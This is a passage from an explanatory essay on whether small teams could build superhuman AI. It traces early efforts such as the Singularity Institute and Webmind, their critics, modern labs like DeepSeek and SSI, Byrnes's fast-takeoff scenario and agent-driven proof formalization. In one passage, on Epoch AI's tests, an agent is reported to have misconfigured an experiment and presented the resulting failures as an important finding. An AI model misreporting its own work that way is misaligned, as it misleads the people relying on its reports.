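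At the same time it published a job description for seed AI programmers. Yudkowsky wrote there that a deeper theory would save time and might let the project get by with fewer people, but "those few people will have to be brilliant". He planned to use an unpublished successor to the 2002 theory. By his standard, hardly anybody qualified. He warned that some people who had understood the published theory at the first attempt still lacked the ability to work on an AI project.

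The Institute was short of money throughout. A fundraising drive from July to October 2004 raised $35,000, enough to fund the $24,000-a-year fellowship for about a year and a half. The investor Peter Thiel then offered to match donations up to $100,000, and the Institute reached that amount in February 2006. Yudkowsky had once written that he would have a reasonable chance of finishing by 2005 if someone gave him $100 million a year.

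The Institute changed its purpose gradually. Until 2006 it stated its mission on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 it also mentioned supporting a community of researchers. By then the Institute was running the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and Yudkowsky was writing the essays on rationality that he had proposed in 2003. In 2013, under its new name, the Institute turned to mathematical research on AI safety. The large donations came after that. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation, granted it $7.7 million over two years. The yearly amount was about 160 times the old fellowship.

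### Webmind, Novamente and Adaptive A.I.

Ben Goertzel's company had far more people, with up to 50 scientists and engineers on its AI project. He and his partners founded it in New York in 1997 as Intelligenesis and later renamed it Webmind. At Yudkowsky's rate of $50,000 each, a staff of 50 would have cost $2.5 million a year in pay alone, 25 times the yearly budget in the plan of January 2000. To fund the research, the company also developed products for sorting documents and predicting markets. It ran out of money in early 2001, after technology shares fell, and the AI was still incomplete.

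Goertzel never got to test his estimate that 15 to 30 people could finish the program in one to three years. Later in 2001 he and several former colleagues started Novamente, which did consulting and other contract work to support a small research group based partly in Brazil. Around 2007 the group showed virtual dogs that learned tricks by imitating users' avatars in the online world Second Life. In 2008 it released part of its code as an open-source project called OpenCog. The Singularity Institute had turned away from open source in 2000, but it helped fund OpenCog, which had a different design. Goertzel was the Institute's director of research at the time.

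Goertzel kept making conditional forecasts. In the title of a 2006 talk, he predicted a positive Singularity in ten years "if we really, really try". Such a forecast is almost impossible to judge, since anyone can say afterward that people did not try hard enough. Lack of money became a weaker excuse in December 2017, when his next venture, SingularityNET, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. SingularityNET has continued the OpenCog work in a redesigned form, but the most capable AI models have come from elsewhere.

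Peter Voss had built up a software company in South Africa and taken it public. In 2001 he founded Adaptive A.I. near Los Angeles to develop a general learning program, and hired about a dozen people. After several years of prototypes, he launched SmartAction in 2008 to sell automated telephone agents to companies with many callers. It found paying customers, so Voss came closer than the others to the "mundane" AI business that Yudkowsky had wanted in January 2000. But SmartAction's work did not lead to a program that could redesign itself, and Voss later left to start another company with the original aim.

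### The objection returns

By 2007 critics could point to the movement's record. Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in the San Francisco area, was one of the most persistent, and wrote a blog attacking what he called superlative technology talk. That October he posted *superlative summary* (2007), in which a correspondent lists Carrico's criticisms and comments on each. One criticism is that people such as Goertzel and Voss had made extreme claims about the near future and been "visibly miscalibrated for years". Another is that transhumanists underestimate the role that ordinary institutions, meaning large corporations, universities and governments, will play in producing major technologies. The correspondent thought this second criticism seemed correct but wanted wide margins of error.

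The examples given there are longer lives and molecular manufacturing, but the point also applies to AI, where it has proved largely right, since corporations with thousands of employees built the leading models. In September 2000, Samantha Atkins had asked how a few people could notice their own mistakes. Carrico relied instead on the general history of technology. His argument doesn't depend on the details of any particular design, so it cannot rule out an exception.

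Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the most thorough criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, in May 2012. He had considered recommending the Institute to donors and decided against it. He thought its picture of the future depended on many specific assumptions that all had to hold. He also argued that developers could build AI as a tool that works out answers and shows them to people, rather than an agent that acts by itself.

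He also objected to the organization itself. It had few endorsements from accomplished outsiders and little of its own to show. Its staff seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people, but he saw no achievements to support this. Much of its activity also had no clear connection with its stated goal. Samantha Atkins had made the same complaint, but he had twelve years of evidence for it. If a few people understand intelligence well enough to build a mind, they should be able to build something lesser that impresses an outsider. The Institute could answer that useful AI programs were a distraction, or even a danger, but then donors had to take its ability on trust.

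Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's director, largely accepted the criticism of its past competence. He said that where Karnofsky was wrong, the Institute was still at fault because it had never explained its arguments clearly, and that it was working on both problems. Yudkowsky replied separately about tools, arguing that a program that planned well enough to be useful could still recommend a plan whose harm its users failed to see, so somebody would have to study the problem of safe goals anyway.

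Neither of them defended the idea that the Institute's small staff would soon build a superhuman AI. The discussion had moved on to whether the Institute's research would help whoever did build one. Karnofsky partly changed his mind on that question, and Open Philanthropy, which he went on to lead, gave the Institute $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. The grants supported safety work and did not imply agreement that a small team could build such an AI.

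### What did Yudkowsky make of it later?

Yudkowsky has disowned his early work more sharply than most of his critics attacked it. On his website, he asked readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. In autobiographical essays in 2008, he wrote that his first plans could have destroyed the world because he had trusted a superintelligence to become benevolent by itself. He thought his great mistake was planning to build the AI first and settle its goals later, and his criticism hardly addressed whether six people could build it.

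Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky, in his accounts of his youth, explains why he was slow to worry about dangerous AI but does not examine why he expected success so soon or overrated his technical ideas. Garfinkel admitted that he had selected unfavorable examples. Yudkowsky was about twenty in the earliest one, but Garfinkel did not consider that especially young. Yudkowsky's defenders objected that the forecast of 2001 was openly a guess by a man of about 21, and that he had long since withdrawn it. Another reader answered that a bad prediction stays on a person's record even after he gives up the opinion behind it.

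Yudkowsky had touched on the forecasts in a dialogue of December 2021, which mentions "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had considered 2020 the most realistic date. He granted that this was relevant, but he disliked people who fail at something and then argue that nobody else could do better. He gave his younger self credit for being plainly wrong in a way he could notice. The exchange of October 2001 supports him on this point. Leitl's safer date was better calibrated, but Yudkowsky could see from his own within twenty years that something in his reasoning had failed.

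### Can an underfunded failure test the idea?

None of these groups came close to a superhuman AI, but their failure is little evidence against small teams. With the computers of 2005, nobody could run gradient descent on the scale that later worked, so small and large teams alike would almost certainly have failed, even if small teams could succeed under good conditions. Cyc also fell short despite its tens of millions of dollars, and nobody takes this as proof that large teams are useless.

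The failures are better evidence against the methods and the forecasts. Yudkowsky had claimed that a small group with the right design would need little money and only modest hardware, so a lack of either does not fully excuse the result. The second step in his sequence mainly required time to think. The Institute paid him for that time from 2000 onward, but it still produced no design that engineers could start building. Webmind had the staff that the Institute lacked, but it got no closer to success.

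The renamed Institute later tested the method with more money. From 2017 it had several million dollars a year and a small group of researchers and engineers, who kept most of their work private. Part of their research aimed at new foundations for AI that people could understand and direct, without relying on gradient descent. In December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. The group wanted to make AI safe and was not racing to build it, so the project did not repeat the plan of 2000. But a lack of money does not explain this further failure to find an alternative to large trained networks.

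The early projects helped produce one successful AI company, though it used different methods. Shane Legg worked for Goertzel at Webmind and later earned a doctorate on the theory of machine intelligence. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That summer Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit and used it to meet Thiel, who became an early investor. DeepMind started with a handful of people who aimed to build a general intelligence, and it trained neural networks by trial and reward. In 2014 its founders sold it to Google, partly to get access to Google's computers.

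## Could a small group do it now?

None of the leading AI developers in December 2026 is small. Anthropic and OpenAI make the strongest models that the public can use, followed by Google.

Whether OpenAI or Anthropic leads depends on the test. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, chip design and AI research, but thought it was bad at software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis with a score of 65, according to O'Shei (2026) in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. The two companies were already close before these releases. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164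 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

Smaller developers are months behind. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, but that is only one kind of skill, and DeepSeek is large compared with the groups discussed on the mailing lists. A handful of people can at least run a good model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card could run open models about as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier, though companies with far more hardware had trained them.

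### Few people or few resources?

DeepSeek became famous as a small team that caught up with much larger companies for very little money. In December 2024 it reported that training its V3 model used 2,048 Nvidia chips for under two months, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Meta had used about eleven times as many chip-hours to train a model of similar quality.

DeepSeek stated in its report that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and failed experiments. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of, paid for the work. In 2021 High-Flyer spent about a billion yuan, or $150 million, on a cluster of some 10,000 Nvidia chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that total spending on chips had passed $500 million, more than 1,600 times the $300,000 in Yudkowsky's plan. The V3 report names about 200 people.

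DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch on its own computers, but it relied on published designs, above all the transformer. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek published its weights and explained its methods at length, so it was not a closed team in the sense used in 2000.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) comes much closer to the Singularity Institute's plan. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build the Toronto image network, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only goal is a safe superintelligence, it keeps its research secret, and it meant to stay small. LinkedIn showed 33 people working there in July 2026, according to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. That count is approximate because it depends on what people put in their profiles.

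The resemblance does not extend to funding. By 智东西's account, SSI had raised $7 billion, over $200 million for each of the 33, without earning any revenue. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) reports that Nvidia then agreed to invest a further $5 billion. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips until then. According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months.

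According to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, Sutskever thinks that scaling up today's language models brings diminishing returns because they generalize poorly to new situations, so at SSI he is looking for a way of learning more like the brain's. But he also said that SSI had research worth scaling and could scale it with a large Nvidia computer. He wants ten times as much hardware, which suggests that hardware would still matter with a different method.

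Nobody outside SSI can judge how far it has come. It had no product in July, and in late August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one might appear soon. Nvidia looked at SSI's secret research before investing, which is some evidence that SSI has found something. But Nvidia also sells the chips, so it gains a prominent customer even if the research fails. Nvidia made a similar deal in March with Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati had helped found the year before. In July that lab released its first model trained on Nvidia hardware, according to 卜's *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*.

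Small groups with little money have also had successes, on a smaller scale. In January 2025 ten researchers, several of them at Stanford, published a model called s1. They took an open model from Alibaba and trained it on a thousand problems, along with worked reasoning that a Google model had written. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip per hour, but Alibaba and Google had already paid for nearly everything that made it possible. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

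Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, worked without such help. In October 2025 she published, as sole author, a network with only seven million parameters, trained from scratch to solve visual puzzles. It solved 45 percent of the puzzles in a well-known test, more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The result is striking but narrow, since the network can't hold a conversation or write a program.

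| Group | People | Resources | What others supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V3 | about 200 | Over $500 million in chips | Published designs | Close to the frontier |
| SSI | about 33 | $7 billion, then Nvidia's investment | Chips from Google and Nvidia | Nothing public by July 2026 |
| s1 | 10 | About $14 for the final training | Alibaba's weights, Google's answers | Strong at mathematics |
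| Puzzle network | 1 | A few chips for a few days | Published designs and puzzles | Strong at one kind of puzzle |

The groups that aimed at general intelligence had a great deal of money, while the cheap projects either started from a large company's model or aimed at something narrow. This could be because general ability requires training on an enormous scale, or because a cheaper method exists and nobody has found it.

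### A brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks that such a method exists. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends a scenario close to Yudkowsky's old one, in which a small team's obscure program turns into a superintelligence within a short time and on modest hardware. By superintelligence he means an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Most researchers he talks to consider the scenario extremely unlikely or already refuted. His argument has four main premises:

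1. There is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the genome that specifies the brain is small. The same brain design that evolved on the savannah later invented farming, computers and rockets.
2. Language models lack this core and will never reach superintelligence. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which gives them a quick start but limits them to roughly what people already know.
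3. A method like the brain's would need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming card could train and run an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person.
4. Once the method does anything that looks like general intelligence, superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models.

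The third premise would make training very cheap. Byrnes expects it to take a thousandth of the computing used for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, a large model of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so a thousandth is 2.5 × 10²¹. One H100 chip at 40 percent of full speed would finish in 72 days, for about $3,500 at $2 an hour. The $300,000 in Yudkowsky's plan would pay for about 85 such runs. Byrnes doesn't defend the estimate in this essay. He bases it on his views about what the brain computes, which most of his readers can't check.

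The fourth premise rests on a comparison with AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess. A system that learns from scratch cannot copy human skill, so most of the difficulty is in reaching human level. After that, more training with the same procedure improves it further. Byrnes lists several easy improvements for a brain-like AI: more neurons, higher speed, stronger curiosity, and copies that share what they learn. If progress stalled, developers could also use techniques from about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would start to make sense once somebody understood the main idea.

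On these premises, Byrnes expects the AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in at most two years, possibly within a single training run. Yudkowsky had relied on the program to redesign itself. Byrnes thinks self-improvement could shorten the last part of this process but isn't necessary, because an AI able to do excellent AI research would already be good at everything else. He also drops the idea that programmers write the mind by hand. He thinks the core of intelligence is a learning algorithm, which fits the main lesson of the past twenty years.

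### What do his critics say?

Byrnes anticipates the objection that somebody would already have found such a powerful method, since it would be worth a fortune. He admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare. But he points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that when he wrote, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize. He adds that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

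He also anticipated the objection that language models might discover the new method themselves. He doubts they will, because he expects them to remain research tools, like search engines. He also says it would not matter much, because his subject is the period after the discovery. But it does matter for a small group, because if the best language models make the discovery, the companies that own them will probably have it first.

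Several readers doubted that the brain's secret is still undiscovered. One thought the cortex builds a predictive model of the world, roughly as a transformer does, and that language models lack only the functions of other brain regions. If so, a superhuman AI would be a language model with those functions added, and the companies that already have language models would have a long lead. Another noted that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. A third person replied that these designs might share a weakness because they all belong to the same general approach.

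Others accepted that a better method exists but saw no reason to expect it soon. Neuroscience is an old field, yet its researchers have not found the method, and a working brain may depend on many details that the genome does not specify. One reader replied that hardware had only recently become cheap enough for the search. He estimated that about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost $200,000 and would cost $30,000 five years later. A laboratory with a modest grant could then afford to try many designs at full scale, which nobody could do in 2001. Byrnes guesses that general AI is 5 to 25 years away.

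Readers also asked whether the contrast Byrnes drew between a brain and a language model was as sharp as he thought, since AIs could teach themselves new skills. He answered that when people discuss preparing a language model to run a restaurant, they usually propose collecting emails and files from successful restaurants, or building a simulated restaurant for training. No human owner has ever learned the business that way, he said. Owners open a restaurant and work out how to run it as they go, and he expects a brain-like AI to do the same.

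The premise about language models has become harder to defend. One reply was that training by reward can take a model past human knowledge wherever a computer can check the answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists solutions to two open problems in black hole physics among its early testing results, so imitation does not confine the model to what people already know. But solving physics problems doesn't meet Byrnes's own test, which is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

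His best evidence is still the brain, which shows that a learner can become generally intelligent with far less text than a language model is trained on. The genome's small size also limits how long the description of such a learner has to be, but not how hard that description is to find. A twelve-digit combination lock has a short solution too, yet finding it at one try per second could take over 30,000 years.

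### A thousand assistants

A small group can now give some of its work to AI agents. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. In 11 days, dozens of AI agents directed by one researcher, Tianyi Peng, rewrote every step in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the agents wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

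Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in London, had started a community project for the same purpose in 2024 and expected it to take years. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he congratulated Anthropic on finishing first. He noted that the agents had followed a 1995 account of the proof, while he was working on a more modern one. The agents had translated known mathematics on an enormous scale rather than discovering new mathematics.

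Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had built a platform that solved this by mapping each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can look up which unproved pieces are ready for work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without this platform or a researcher to steer them. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 results from the first proof. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database.

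A thousand people who all had to coordinate with one another would have 499,500 links between them, and by Brooks's reasoning they would get nothing done. The agents avoided this because each statement is exact and the computer checks each proof, so one agent can use another's result without understanding the proof.

Together the agents worked 28,700 hours, about 14 years of full-time work for one person. The first run produced roughly six billion output tokens and the second about two billion. At Fable 5.2's public price of $40 per million output tokens, the runs would cost about $240,000 and $80,000. The full bill would be higher because Anthropic charges separately for what the agents read, but these sums are comparable with the budget for two programmers in January 2000. One person with a thousand agents now fairly fits Leitl's description of the head of an AI project as a glorified administrator.

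Building a superhuman AI differs from translating a proof because nobody has an exact statement of what to build, and no program can certify that a research idea is good. Epoch AI tested agents on such loosely defined work by giving them tasks from its own office and grading the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. The agent then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

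The second round covered newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Agents with these habits add a great deal of labor to a small private team, but little of the independent criticism that Samantha Atkins thought such a team would lack.

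These weaknesses may not last. The best average score in October was 65 percent of what Epoch AI asks of an employee, and Fable 5.2 reached 82 percent in November. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people using Fable 5 sped up a training program as much in 4.4 hours as people using an older Claude model did in eight. Inventing new methods is harder for agents. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that agents achieved at most 15 percent of the improvement from one training technique that people had invented.

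A group that relies on agents also relies on whoever trained them. Anthropic's first proof came from an internal research model and the second from an early version of Fable 5.2, so the company could use both models before its customers could. The companies also run their models at cost, while customers pay the listed price. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of service both forbid customers to use a model's output to develop a competing model. Six people with a thousand rented agents are a small team in that few people make the decisions, but thousands of others built their tools. Their supplier is also their competitor, and it can raise the price or cut them off.

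### What would a small group need?

With today's methods, a small group needs enough money to train a frontier model and some advantage that keeps it ahead of companies with far more chips. It would not need that money if it had a method of the kind Byrnes describes, but it would have to find the method first. It might also have AI agents do the research, if they were good enough and larger competitors did not have better ones.

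| Condition | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good published methods and plenty of text to start from | Holds |
| Enough computing power for experiments on the scale of a human lifetime | Holds for a group with a few hundred thousand dollars |
| Enough money to train a frontier model | Holds for a few groups with famous founders, such as SSI |
| A general method far cheaper than training language models | Nobody has demonstrated one |
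| Agents that can carry out AI research and catch their own mistakes | Does not hold yet |
| Agents as good as those inside the largest companies | Does not hold, because the companies use them first |

If a small group found a cheap way to train a superintelligence, Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of individuals and organizations could use the method once it was known, and a company with a million chips could run it on a much larger scale. To protect its lead, the group would have to keep the method secret until its AI was far ahead, which could take up to two years. At thirty person-years, the last stretch of work would take six people five years, so a small closed team could manage it. But Byrnes expects the ideas that lead up to it to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code.
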